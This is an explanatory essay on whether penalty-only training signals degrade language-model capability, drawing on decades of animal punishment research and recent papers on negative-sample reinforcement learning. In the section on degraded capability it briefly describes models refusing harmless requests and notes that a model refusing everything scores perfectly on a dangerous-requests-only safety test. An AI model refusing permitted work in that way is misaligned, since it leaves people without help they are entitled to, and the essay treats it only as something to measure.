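# Punishment-only training signals: when they degrade capability, and what reinforcing alternatives adds

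## What do punishment and reinforcement mean for animals and for models?

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, and punishment is one that makes it less frequent. Psychologists developed both ideas in experiments on cats, rats and pigeons. Engineers now do something similar with language models, the programs behind chatbots. After a model has learned from a large body of text, they train it further to make some outputs more probable and others less.

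Some of this further training only lowers the probability of outputs marked as bad, without specifying what should replace them. Psychologists have long made the same criticism of punishment. WSU Pressbooks' *Module 6*, a textbook chapter on learning, lists among punishment's faults that it conveys little information about how to act. Training a model this way might make it worse at its job, but the evidence is mixed. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on their wrong answers alone and nearly matched methods that also use right ones. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used rewards that were never positive and found that training collapsed. Part of the difficulty is that one phrase covers several different procedures, so the terms need to be defined first.

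### A rat and a lever

Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Staddon and Cerutti (2003), in *Operant conditioning*, describe operant behaviour as behaviour "controlled" by its consequences. The usual example is a hungry rat in a chamber with a lever. When the rat presses the lever, a food pellet drops, and the rat comes to press more often. The pellet is a reinforcer because it increases the pressing.

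On an intermittent schedule, only some presses produce a pellet. In a common version, a timer runs for an unpredictable time after each pellet, and the first press after it runs out produces the next one. In the WSU Pressbooks example, the waits are 30, 15, 25 and 10 seconds, an average of 20 seconds. Rats on this schedule press at a steady rate with hardly any pauses, which makes it easier for an experimenter to see whether something else has slowed them down.

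*Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) describes the simplest punishment experiment. The rat already presses for food, and then its presses start to deliver a brief foot shock as well. The rat presses less or stops. This is positive punishment, where "positive" means only that the press adds something. Negative punishment removes something wanted, as when pellets drop into the tray on their own every so often and a press cancels the next one.

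Extinction is easy to confuse with negative punishment because both involve missing food. In extinction, the experimenter disconnects the feeder, so the rat no longer gets pellets whether it presses or holds still. Under negative punishment, the rat loses food only by pressing. Once the feeder is off, a rat that used to get a pellet for every press gives up quickly, while one that was fed on an intermittent schedule keeps pressing for longer.

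*B. F. Skinner's evolving views of punishment* (Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto, 2019) distinguishes procedural from functional definitions of punishment. Under a procedural definition, adding something unpleasant or removing something pleasant is punishment whatever the animal does next, while under a functional definition it is punishment only if the behaviour becomes less frequent. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues use a functional definition, so a shock that the rat can feel but that doesn't suppress its behaviour is not a punisher. The functional definition is also more useful for models, because someone can attach a negative number to an output without making that output less probable.

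To count as punishment, the shock also has to depend on the lever press. Many experiments called punishment deliver the shock regardless of what the animal does. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues point out that this is fear conditioning, in which the rat learns that a sound or a place predicts shock.

None of these arrangements gives the rat a better alternative. An experimenter can add one by rewarding presses on a second lever while rewarding presses on the old lever less or not at all. Psychologists call this differential reinforcement of alternative behaviour, or DRA.

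### One prompt, four answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the text it has to respond to), the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their method with a simple arithmetic problem that asks how many apples Alice has if she starts with 3, buys 2 more and gives 1 to a friend. Suppose the answer is a single token and only four tokens have any chance of being chosen. The logits here are invented.

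| Answer | Logit | Probability | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5" (leaves out the gift) | 2 | 64.4% | −0.44 |
| "4" (correct) | 1 | 23.7% | −1.44 |
| "6" (adds everything up) | 0 | 8.7% | −2.44 |
| "1" (the apple given away) | −1 | 3.2% | −3.44 |

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

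$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For "4" that comes to 2.72 divided by 11.48, or 0.237. The probabilities always sum to one, so training that takes probability away from "5" necessarily puts it somewhere else. (A rat that stops pressing can just sit there.)

The last column is the natural logarithm of the probability, or log-likelihood. *Course Prereqs*, Lambert's refresher for a course on training language models, explains that the probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and that logarithms turn this product into a sum, which is easier to compute with. A log-likelihood of zero means certainty, and the log-likelihood falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

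In reinforcement learning, a model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for any given prompt is called a policy. The model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward, and an update (a small change to the model's internal numbers) makes that output more or less probable.

Suppose a checking program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct answer is "4", and the model's four samples are "5", "5", "4" and "5". The average reward is 0.25. Many methods use an average like this as a baseline and subtract it from each reward to get the advantage, which here is +0.75 for the "4" and −0.25 for each "5". Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The "5" therefore becomes less likely even though its reward was zero, and rewards of 0 for correct and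 −1 for wrong would have produced the same four advantages. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates less noisy.

Those four samples were on-policy, meaning the current model had just produced them. An answer from a different model, or from an older version of the same one, is off-policy. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) also describes a looser usage, in which researchers who train models on pairs of better and worse answers often count data as on-policy if it came from the same edition of the model, even from a copy saved before that training began. The strict sense is the one that matters for penalties, because the model's probabilities may have changed a lot since an older copy wrote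 the answer.

Two more measures describe the policy as a whole. Entropy is a number for how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The apple table has an entropy of 0.95. An even split between the four answers would give 1.39, and certainty about one of them would give 0.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. On the apple question the chance of success is 24% with one try, 66% with four and 89% with eight. Running exactly *k* samples per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Zhu and colleagues draw a larger number *n*, count the correct ones *c*, and average this over the problems:

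$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With ten samples, two of them correct, Pass@5 works out at 78%.

### The trouble with "negative reinforcement"

In psychology, negative reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent by removing something unpleasant. For example, a rat presses a lever more often if pressing it turns off an electric current in the chamber floor. The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper uses "negative reinforcement" to mean lowering the probability of wrong answers, which is close to the opposite.

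The confusion is older than machine learning. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who did most to establish the field, wrote in 1935 of "negative conditioning" when a shock weakened lever-pressing, and by 1938 he was calling the same thing "negative reinforcement", according to Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto's study of his early terminology. The machine-learning usage therefore has a precedent in psychology, but it contradicts what introductory psychology courses now teach.

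From here on, "reinforcement" means making a behavior or output more likely. "Punishment" applies to animals and people, while the term for models is "penalty", an update that lowers the probability of an output. Training is penalty-only if every update is a penalty and none directly raises the probability of a chosen output.

### Three procedures that go by one name

A training signal can look punishment-only in at least three ways.

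One form of punishment for a model is a loss that lowers the probability of listed outputs. (A loss is the quantity that training minimizes.) Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) used such a loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce repetition. For each listed token *c*, it adds the term −log(1 − *p*(*c*)), which shrinks to zero as the token's probability does. In the basic version, the list holds the tokens that have already appeared in the passage, except the true next one. Welleck and colleagues combined this loss with ordinary training that raises the probability of the true next token, so their results don't show what the penalty would do alone. Even with ordinary training, the basic version can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens, according to *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022).

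Reinforcement learning that updates only on failed samples takes its targets from the model's own current mistakes, so it needs no list of targets. Zhu and colleagues took 1,024 mathematics problems at a time, sampled eight answers to each, set the correct ones aside and lowered the probability of the rest. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, the updates on that problem stop. On the test problems of MATH, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the first-attempt accuracy of a model with seven billion parameters rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that also learns from successes, reached 76.6%.

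Some reward scales never rise above zero, such as 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Whether this amounts to penalty-only training depends on how the reward is then processed, because subtracting a baseline can turn the zero into a positive advantage. In a related result, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged under the objectives it studies. Without a baseline, though, a correct answer produces no reward-driven update and a wrong one produces a penalty, which makes this failure-only training.

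Hu and colleagues tried that bare version on small models, with a single training problem and a single sampled answer per round. Training diverged, and accuracy on test problems dropped sharply. With rewards of 1 and 0 in the same set-up, training worked well. One model with a billion parameters improved from about 2% to about 40% on the MATH test set.

The signs of the reward updates match in the two experiments, but one model gained twelve points while the other training run collapsed. The experiments differ in many other ways, including the number of problems, the number of samples per round and the size of the models, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Still, the different outcomes make it hard to accept a single verdict on all training of this sort. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) comes close to giving one when it groups failure-only reinforcement learning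 with training on dispreferred answers and unlearning (removing specified knowledge from a model) as "all cases where specifying what to avoid proves sufficient". This seems hasty, because the penalized outputs can differ in how likely the model was to produce them. Mistakes that a model has just sampled tend to be fairly probable outputs, while a list from elsewhere may contain many that the model would almost never produce, and there is no reason to expect a penalty to have the same effect in both cases.

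### What counts as degraded capability

"Degraded" can mean four things, and a model can suffer one without the others.

Lower accuracy is the obvious one, and Pass@1 measures it.

A loss of variety among correct answers is harder to notice, because accuracy can rise at the same time. When Zhu and colleagues trained only on correct answers, the reverse of their main experiment, Pass@1 on MATH rose from 63.2% to 74.1%, but Pass@256 fell from 96.9% to 91.2%. The model did better on the first try but could no longer find some answers that it used to find with enough tries. Its entropy also dropped. Neither entropy nor Pass@k with many tries is a safe measure on its own, because a program that picked at random among the four apple answers would have the highest possible entropy and a Pass@16 of 99%.

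Incoherent text covers repetition, broken grammar and gibberish. Researchers count repeated phrases or compute perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text. A penalized model has to be compared with the same model before the penalties, since ordinary models also produce a lot of incoherent text. Welleck and colleagues found that when a conventionally trained model always took the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

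The last is refusal of harmless requests. Measuring it requires a separate set of harmless questions, preferably ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a stalled computer process. A mathematics benchmark will not detect it, and neither will a safety test that contains only dangerous requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on that test.

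## What does punishment do to the punished response?

Punishment, by definition, makes a response less frequent. How much less frequent, for how long, and whether the animal has lost the habit or still has it and holds back are separate questions. Psychologists disagreed about them for decades, partly because some used electric shocks as punishment while others only said "wrong".

### From "wrong" to electric shock

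In 1913, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote that a satisfying outcome strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, and that an annoying outcome weakens it. In his later experiments, people chose among possible answers, and the experimenter said "right" or "wrong" after each choice. Hearing "right" made people much more likely to repeat a choice, but hearing "wrong" made them only a little less likely to. Thorndike concluded in 1932 that punishing a connection "weakened it little or not at all" (quoted in Church, 1963, *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*). He dropped the claim that annoying outcomes weaken connections, and nobody had seriously revived it by 1971, according to Dunham's *Punishment*, published that year.

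The word "wrong" is a weak punisher, though, because it doesn't hurt and it rules out one answer without pointing to another. Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, complained that Thorndike had based his conclusions almost entirely on painless punishments like this, and that the next experiments, by B. F. Skinner, also used very mild ones.

Skinner's rats pressed a lever for food that became available at fixed intervals, probably four minutes. To punish a press, he made the lever spring back and slap the rat's paw. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto describe five such experiments, published in 1938. In most of them, Skinner also stopped the food (extinction) and counted how often the rats pressed before they gave up. The slaps slowed the pressing, but the rats later made up for it, and Skinner concluded that the total number of presses hadn't changed. He thought reinforcement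 built up a reserve of future presses and extinction used it up. In his view, the slaps only delayed the presses, because the lever now set off an emotional state in which the rat pressed less.

By 1950 Skinner had given up the reserve, which made bad predictions about animals fed on intermittent schedules, but he kept the conclusion he had drawn from it. In 1953 he still wrote that punishment reduces a tendency immediately but perhaps not permanently.

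William Estes, whose research Skinner advised, tested whether a harsher punisher would work better. In one of his 1944 experiments, he trained two groups of rats for an hour on a four-minute schedule and a third group for five hours. Then he stopped the food for all of them. For the first forty minutes without food, he shocked the rats each time they pressed the lever, except in one of the one-hour groups, which served as the control. On each of the next four days, every rat had an hour with the lever, without food or shocks.

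The shocked rats pressed far less during the forty minutes, but their pressing increased again over the following days. The group with one hour of training caught up with the control group, and the group with five hours overtook it.

"Recovery" here means only that the shocked rats returned to the control rats' rate of pressing, which was itself falling because the food never came back. The overtaking is poor evidence that rats make up for lost presses, because the control group had only a fifth as much training as the group that overtook it. Estes also acknowledged that long and severe punishment could delay recovery indefinitely.

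Estes suspected that the shocks had made his rats afraid of the chamber. To test this, he shocked every press for ten minutes, again without food, then returned some of the rats to the chamber for two one-hour stays with the lever removed. When the lever was back, their pressing recovered much faster than that of rats that had spent the time elsewhere. In a separate experiment that Church recounts, Estes delivered shocks about every thirty seconds, avoiding the time during and just after a press. Pressing fell by roughly as much as when presses had caused the shocks. If fear of the chamber fully explained these results, punishment had little effect specific to the punished response.

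### Does it matter what the shock follows?

Later experiments showed that it matters a great deal whether the shock depends on the response. In 1956 Nathan Azrin trained pigeons to peck a key for food and lit the key orange during periods that included shock. The birds pecked much less if the shock followed a peck than if it came regardless of what they did. To explain Estes's result, Church suggested that a severe shock will stop nearly all pressing however the experimenter delivers it, so the difference shows up only with weaker shocks. He cited an experiment in which a shock of 0.28 milliamperes suppressed pressing when it followed a press but not when it merely followed a signal.

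More recent evidence comes from yoked designs, in which one rat's presses deliver shocks to itself and a partner at the same time, while the partner's own presses have no effect on the shocks. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews two such studies. The shocks did not affect how much the partners pressed for food or cocaine.

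Church had warned about this design. Suppose rats differ in how easily shocks deter them. If a sensitive rat controls the shocks, it stops early, so its tougher partner gets few shocks and keeps pressing. If the tough rat has control, it presses until it has had enough shocks to stop, and by then its sensitive partner has stopped too. Averaged over many pairs, the rats in control press less even if it makes no difference whether the shock follows a press. I would still not discard the yoked results, because Marchant and colleagues also cite an experiment in which shocks at random times left pressing for alcohol unchanged.

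Fear still plays a part early on. In the studies that Marchant and colleagues review, rats learned to fear the situation during the first punished session, and towards the end of that session they began to learn which response brought the shock. Estes's punishment sessions lasted ten minutes, so they may have covered mostly the first stage.

### Intensity, timing and food

Azrin's 1960 experiments explain much of the earlier disagreement. He implanted electrodes in pigeons' backs and trained the birds to peck a key for food. Then he followed every peck with a shock, usually lasting less than a tenth of a second, and varied the voltage over many sessions. At 10 volts the birds pecked as before. At 80 volts they pecked less but didn't stop, and at 130 volts, with slightly longer shocks, they stopped completely. Church reports a similar 1962 result for rats that found both food and shock at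 the end of an alley. A 75-volt shock made no clear difference, 150 volts slowed the rats down, and at 300 or 600 volts they stopped running within a few trials.

The voltage a psychologist chose could therefore determine whether punishment did nothing, worked for a while, worked partly or worked completely. Solomon listed the same four outcomes in his 1963 address *Punishment*, and called it an irresponsible oversimplification to describe punishment as typically effective or typically ineffective.

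In the same year, William Holz and Azrin compared punishment with other ways of getting rid of a pigeon's learned response. Punishment reduced responding faster, more completely and for longer than extinction, satiation (feeding the bird until it no longer wanted food) or a change in the stimuli around the bird. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that punishment only postpones behaviour, although that view came from experiments with much milder punishers.

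The effect of a punisher's intensity also depends on what the animal is used to. Solomon noted that a punisher works less well if the experimenter raises its intensity slowly than if it starts at full strength. The title of Rachlin's (1966) pigeon study, *Recovery of responses during mild punishment*, indicates that punished responses can recover even while a weak punisher continues.

Punishment suppresses a response less when it is delayed. In a 1959 experiment that Church describes, Leon Kamin taught rats to avoid a shock by crossing to the other half of a box, then shocked them for crossing. The shock came at once for some rats and 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds later for others. The longer the delay, the more often the rats crossed before they stopped. Even the rats with a 40-second delay stopped well before rats that received no shocks, so some of the effect didn't depend on timing.

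In an extreme example of well-timed punishment, ten dogs received a shock to the foreleg as they began to eat. They stopped eating after an average of 1.7 shocks and refused food in that apparatus on the next three test days, when they had twenty chances a day to eat. Three other dogs received the shock when the food appeared, before they started eating, and they continued to eat.

More consistent punishment also suppresses a response more. Rats that press a lever for milk, for example, press less the more often shocks follow their presses. But punishing only some responses can still work. In the drug experiments that Marchant and colleagues review, researchers shocked the rats on only a fraction of their presses.

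The effect of punishment also depends on what reward the response still brings. Solomon pointed out that most experiments in which punishment had only a passing effect gave the animal no other way to get food, so it could "take a chance or go hungry". Adding another way changes the result considerably. The reinforcement schedule matters as well. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* compared rats rewarded according to elapsed time with rats rewarded according to the number of presses, and concluded that the schedule changes how sensitive an animal is to punishment. One would expect some difference, because a rat on the time-based schedule can press much less and lose little reward, while a rat on the press-based schedule loses reward with every press it skips.

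Punishing a response with shock can backfire if the animal originally learned the response, such as running, to escape shock. Solomon reports that the animal often responds more vigorously at first, and that a different unpleasant stimulus, such as a loud horn, suppresses the response better. The initial increase makes sense because the animal has learned to respond to shock in that way.

### The response comes back in the old place

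A rat that stops pressing a lever when punished in one place may still press in another. Marchant and colleagues describe the standard test, called ABA renewal after the order of the chambers. A rat learns to press for a drug in chamber A. It then moves to a distinct chamber, B, where presses still deliver the drug but some also deliver a shock, and it presses much less. When the experimenter returns it to A, with both drug and shock switched off, it presses more than it did in B. Experimenters have found this with alcohol, cocaine and food.

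So the punished rat still remembers what it learned in A. It has also learned what pressing leads to in B, but this new learning has little effect outside B. Punishment can therefore suppress a response completely without erasing any of the original learning, and an experimenter who tested the rat only in B couldn't tell suppression from erasure.

Pressing that is extinguished in B also returns in A. Renewal is therefore no evidence that punishment is worse than extinction, but it is a reason to distrust any test run only in the training context.

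Extinction and punishment suppress responding through different mechanisms. In work that Marchant and colleagues summarize, temporarily switching off the basolateral amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about good and bad outcomes, made rats seek less cocaine when they returned to context A after extinction, but more when they returned after punishment.

### Shock as a signal that food has stopped

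In 1966, Azrin and Holz offered another explanation for the recovery in Estes's experiment. The shocks began just as the food stopped, so the rats could have used them as a signal that pressing the lever no longer produced food. Once the shocks ended, conditions again resembled those in which pressing had produced food, and the rats tried the lever again. On this account, the shocks could have caused both the drop in pressing and the recovery even if they hadn't hurt.

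Animals can use shock as a signal. Solomon describes cats that learned a shock meant food was available and started eating within five seconds of it. The same shock during a meal made cats retreat and show fear. He also cites an experiment by Holz and Azrin in which animals received shock and food together during training. When the food stopped, shocks kept them responding for longer.

In *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) distinguished between the two explanations by varying whether rats had received the shock while food was still available. All three groups earned food in the first phase and received none afterwards.

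| Group | Phase 1 (food) | Phase 2 (no food) | Phase 3 (no food) | Phase 4 (no food) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shock | shock | none | none |
| 2 | shock | none | shock | none |
| 3 | none | shock | none | none |

Group 3 repeats Estes's arrangement, so a shock reliably signaled that no food was available. The first two groups had earned food and received shocks in the same sessions, so a shock was not a signal of no food. If the rebound occurs only because shocks had signaled no food, it should appear in group 3 but not in group 1 when the shocks end. If it occurs because something unpleasant was removed, both groups should rebound.

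Shahan and colleagues found some evidence of signalling in group 3. Every other change in pressing looked like a response to the arrival or removal of something aversive. Azrin and Holz were partly right about Estes's experiment, but signalling can't account for punishment in general.

### Is punishment reinforcement in reverse?

Many psychologists concluded from the rebound that punishment differs in kind from reinforcement, because it only suppresses a response for a time while reinforcement strengthens it. Shahan and colleagues reject this inference because it assumes that reinforcement has a lasting strengthening effect. Epstein (1985) similarly points out in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement* that a single reinforcer also has only a temporary effect. Rats stop pressing some time after the food stops, but psychologists don't take this as evidence that food is an ineffective reinforcer.

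By 1967 Estes had changed his mind. He thought he had been right in the 1940s to expect symmetry but had looked for the wrong kind. In his new theory, neither reward nor punishment directly strengthens or weakens a learned connection. Instead, food increases the motivation to seek food and shock inhibits it, so a frightened rat presses the lever less even though it knows as well as before what the lever does.

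Most other theories held that a punished response declines because something else takes its place. A rat that backs away from the lever escapes its fear, for instance, and this relief reinforces backing away. Dunham objected in 1971 that there was no direct evidence for such replacements, since experimenters inferred them when the rat stopped pressing and didn't measure what it did instead. Estes also objected that rats usually take much longer to learn an avoidance response than to stop making a punished one.

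Choice experiments turn the dispute into arithmetic. When two keys or levers pay at different rates, animals tend to divide their responses in proportion to the reinforcers they get from each, a regularity known as the matching law. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* gives it in this form, where *B* stands for responses per hour and *R* for reinforcers per hour:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

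Now let *P* stand for punishers per hour and *c* for the number of reinforcers that one punisher is worth. A direct-suppression model subtracts the punishers for a response from the reinforcers for that same response:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2} = \frac{R_1-cP_1}{(R_1-cP_1)+(R_2-cP_2)}$$

A competitive-suppression model leaves the reinforcers alone and adds each response's punishers to the other side, as though a shock for pressing one lever were a reason to press the other:

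$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2} = \frac{R_1+cP_2}{(R_1+cP_2)+(R_2+cP_1)}$$

The first formula treats punishment as reinforcement with a minus sign. The second formalizes the theory that punishment works by strengthening alternative responses.

Suppose key 1 delivers 60 pellets an hour and key 2 delivers 30, and that one shock cancels one pellet (*c* = 1). The table shows the share of pecks each model predicts for key 1.

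| Shocks per hour (key 1, key 2) | Direct suppression | Competitive suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10, 10 | 71.4% | 63.6% |
| 20, 20 | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| 20, 0 | 57.1% | 54.5% |

Shocks on key 1 alone hardly distinguish the models, since both predict a move to key 2, but equal shocks on both keys do. One model subtracts 20 from each side, leaving 40 against 10, which makes the richer key relatively better than before. The other adds 20 to each side, giving 80 against 50, which makes the two keys more alike.

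Fontes and colleagues (2025), in *Punishment and dynamic choice*, ran both tests. Each session had seven parts with no signal to tell them apart, and each part reinforced the two responses in a different ratio. In the first experiment, both responses produced punishers at the same rate, and the researchers raised that rate over blocks of sessions. The subjects came to favour the richer response more strongly, as subtraction predicts and competition does not, but further increases in punishment did not strengthen this preference any more. The table's first increase, up from 66.7%, occurred, but its increase from 71.4% to 80% did not.

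In the second experiment, one response produced punishers more often than the other, and the subjects moved away from it. Fontes and colleagues describe the result with a more flexible form of the matching law, which *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* sets out:

$$\log\frac{B_1}{B_2} = a\,\log\frac{R_1}{R_2} + \log b$$

Here *a* is sensitivity, how strongly choice follows the difference in reinforcement, and *b* is bias, a constant preference for one side regardless of reinforcement. Unequal punishment biased choice towards the less punished response, and its effects on *a* and *b* differed from those of equal punishment.

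Fontes and colleagues concluded that both experiments count against the modified direct-suppression model they tested. A constant bias is hard to reconcile with the model's subtraction. The bias multiplies the ratio of responses by the same factor at every reinforcement rate, whereas subtracting 20 pellets' worth removes a third of a 60-pellet key's value and two thirds of a 30-pellet key's. The competitive model is no better, because it predicts the wrong direction for the first experiment's result. Punishment does reduce the response it follows, under some conditions to zero, but nobody yet has a formula that predicts by how much.

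## Does punishment spread to other behaviour?

Punishing one response can change others that were never punished. Epstein recalls that Skinner wrote of the "unfortunate by-products" of punishment in 1953, and the behaviour analyst Murray Sidman made them the main argument of his 1989 book, *Coercion and Its Fallout*. The alleged side effects are a general slowing of behaviour, escape and avoidance, aggression, and resistance to whoever does the punishing. Some of these have much better evidence than others, and experimenters have also found that unpunished behaviour can increase, which is the opposite of general slowing.

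### Sidman's case against coercion

Sidman used "coercion" to mean punishment together with negative reinforcement, such as threats that people obey to avoid being punished. In *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion*, adapted from the book, Sidman (1993) argued that punishment can stop a behaviour but cannot put anything in its place. He held that it teaches people only how to escape or avoid punishment, often in ways the punisher didn't intend.

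Sidman's best example is the Code of Hammurabi, an ancient Babylonian set of laws. He says a doctor whose patient lost an eye would lose one too, although the Code's actual penalty was to cut off the surgeon's hands. He accepts that the law may have made doctors more careful, but he thinks many very ill patients must have gone without treatment, because no doctor would risk an eye or an arm on a doubtful case.

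Sidman also argued that punishment spreads by association. Pupils whose teachers humiliate them come to dislike the teachers, the school and learning, and "anyone who uses shock becomes a shock". People who cannot get away eventually fight back, which behaviour analysts call countercontrol. Therapists are also rewarded for using shock when it stops a client's self-injury for an afternoon. Sidman accepted punishment in emergencies, such as when someone is about to do themselves serious harm, but not as a principle of treatment.

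Sidman wrote that rigorous laboratory data supported him, but the paper describes none of the experiments. Many of its examples, such as vandalism in schools and staff turnover under threatening managers, have plausible causes other than punishment, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### A warning that slows everything down

The best evidence for a general slowing comes from conditioned suppression, which Estes and Skinner reported in 1941. A rat presses a lever for food at a steady rate. Occasionally a tone sounds and ends with an unavoidable shock. After some pairings, the rat presses much less during the tone, even though pressing still brings food and has no effect on the shock.

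Experimenters measure this with a suppression ratio:

$$\text{suppression ratio} = \frac{\text{press rate during the cue}}{\text{press rate during the cue} + \text{press rate without it}}$$

A rat that normally presses 30 times a minute and presses 10 times a minute during the tone has a ratio of 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25. A ratio of 0.5 means the tone makes no difference, and 0 means the rat stops pressing during the tone.

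The slowing can be broad and long-lasting. Weiss (1968, *Some effects of the conditioned suppression paradigm on operant discrimination performance*) used lights to signal to rats when food was available, and found that a warning of shock could suppress pressing across the whole schedule. Hoffman and colleagues (1963, *Stimulus aspects of aversive controls*) tested pigeons two and a half years after their last shock. The warning tone still suppressed their pecking, though the effect weakened with each test without shock.

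None of these shocks depended on what the animal did, so this was fear conditioning, not punishment. A rat shocked for pressing might still react the same way if it attributes the shock to the chamber or the tone instead of the press.

### When unpunished behaviour increases

Brethower and Reynolds (1962), in *A facilitative effect of punishment on unpunished behavior*, shocked pigeons for some of their pecks at a key that produced food. The birds pecked less when pecks brought shocks and more when they didn't. Psychologists call this increase in unpunished behaviour "punishment contrast".

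Contrast also occurs when no food is at stake. Lattal and colleagues (1972), in *Punishment contrast during free-operant avoidance*, found it in animals that were responding to postpone shocks. When responses in one part of the session also produced a shock, the animals responded less in that part and more in the other. Making up for lost food therefore can't be the whole explanation for the birds' behaviour.

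Contrast is a side effect of punishment, and it may be unwelcome. The behaviour that increases may be a second bad habit, or the same habit in a place where nobody punishes it. An observer who watches only the punished response will miss the increase.

### Which lever brings the shock?

*Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019) measured fear and punishment in the same rats at the same time. Forty-eight hungry rats were trained to press two levers that each produced a food pellet about every thirty seconds. Then, in six one-hour sessions, one lever also produced a ten-second warning (a tone for some rats, a flashing light for others) that ended in a brief foot shock. The warning and shock came about once a minute at most, however fast the rat pressed. The other lever produced a different signal with no shock.

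How often the rat pressed during the warning signal showed how much it feared the shock, while its presses between signals showed whether it had learned which lever to avoid.

On average the rats shifted to the safe lever, but they fell into two groups. Fifteen rats pressed the punished lever much less and the safe one about as much as before. The other 33 slowed down modestly on both, much as rats do when shocks arrive regardless of their behaviour. These 33 seem not to have learned that one lever was causing the shocks. They were not hungrier or braver than the rest, since the two groups had pressed equally often before the shocks began and the warning slowed them by similar amounts.

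These results are hard to reconcile with Estes's 1940s theory that punishment works mainly by frightening the animal. If that were right, the rats most afraid of the warning should have avoided the punished lever most. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues found only one significant correlation between the two measures, a negative one on the first day.

Stronger shocks didn't make the insensitive rats avoid the lever as much as the others did. The researchers raised the shock from 0.3 milliamperes to as much as 0.6 between sessions if a rat wasn't slowing down, so the insensitive rats had larger increases. Differences in shock strength did not account for how much the rats avoided the lever. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, shocks of 0.3 to 0.4 milliamperes had almost eliminated pressing for food, so the shocks here were probably strong enough to work as punishers.

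The division into two groups is partly a product of the statistics, since three or four groups fitted the data about as well. In the three-group version, 17 sensitive rats pressed the safe lever less for the first two sessions and then more than they had before any shocks. They went from general suppression to something like contrast as they learned which lever was dangerous. Four other rats, all female, almost stopped pressing both levers at first and began to tell them apart only in the fourth session.

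A rat might also know which lever is dangerous but be unable to hold back. A general lack of restraint is unlikely, because the insensitive rats did hold back during the warning, but rats can't report what they know.

### Asking people what they had learned

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, turned the experiment into a computer game for 135 psychology students. Players clicked on two planets, and each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, clicks on one planet also had a 20% chance of bringing a hostile spaceship, which appeared after a second and a half, stayed for six seconds and then took a fifth of the player's points. The other planet brought a harmless ship. Half the times a ship appeared, the player could give up 50 points for a shield.

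By the end, 43 players strongly preferred the safe planet and 92 showed no such preference. Both groups disliked the attacks equally and could say which ship attacked, but the 92 were much worse at saying which planet brought which ship.

Players' beliefs about which planet caused attacks followed from their beliefs about which ship each planet brought and which ship attacked. Multiplying a player's belief that a planet brings a ship by their belief that the ship attacks, then adding the results for both ships, came close to what the player said when asked about the planet directly. As an invented example, suppose a player puts the chance of attack at 0.9 for the hostile ship and 0.1 for the harmless one.

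| Player's belief about the planets | Blame on the punished planet | Blame on the safe planet |
|---|---|---|
| Each brings its own ship (0.9 against 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Either ship could come from either planet (0.5 each) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second player understands the danger perfectly well and still has no reason to change planets.

Beliefs about attacks were enough to put 84.7% of the players in the right group, compared with 68% if everyone had been labelled insensitive. Questionnaires on impulsivity, anxiety and sensitivity to threat did not distinguish the groups.

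The insensitive players bought about as many shields as the others, but they didn't reliably save them for the ship they identified as hostile. Ignorance about the planets cannot explain that, so some of these players may have had trouble acting on what they knew. The researchers also measured beliefs without changing them, so it is unclear whether the beliefs drove the choices.

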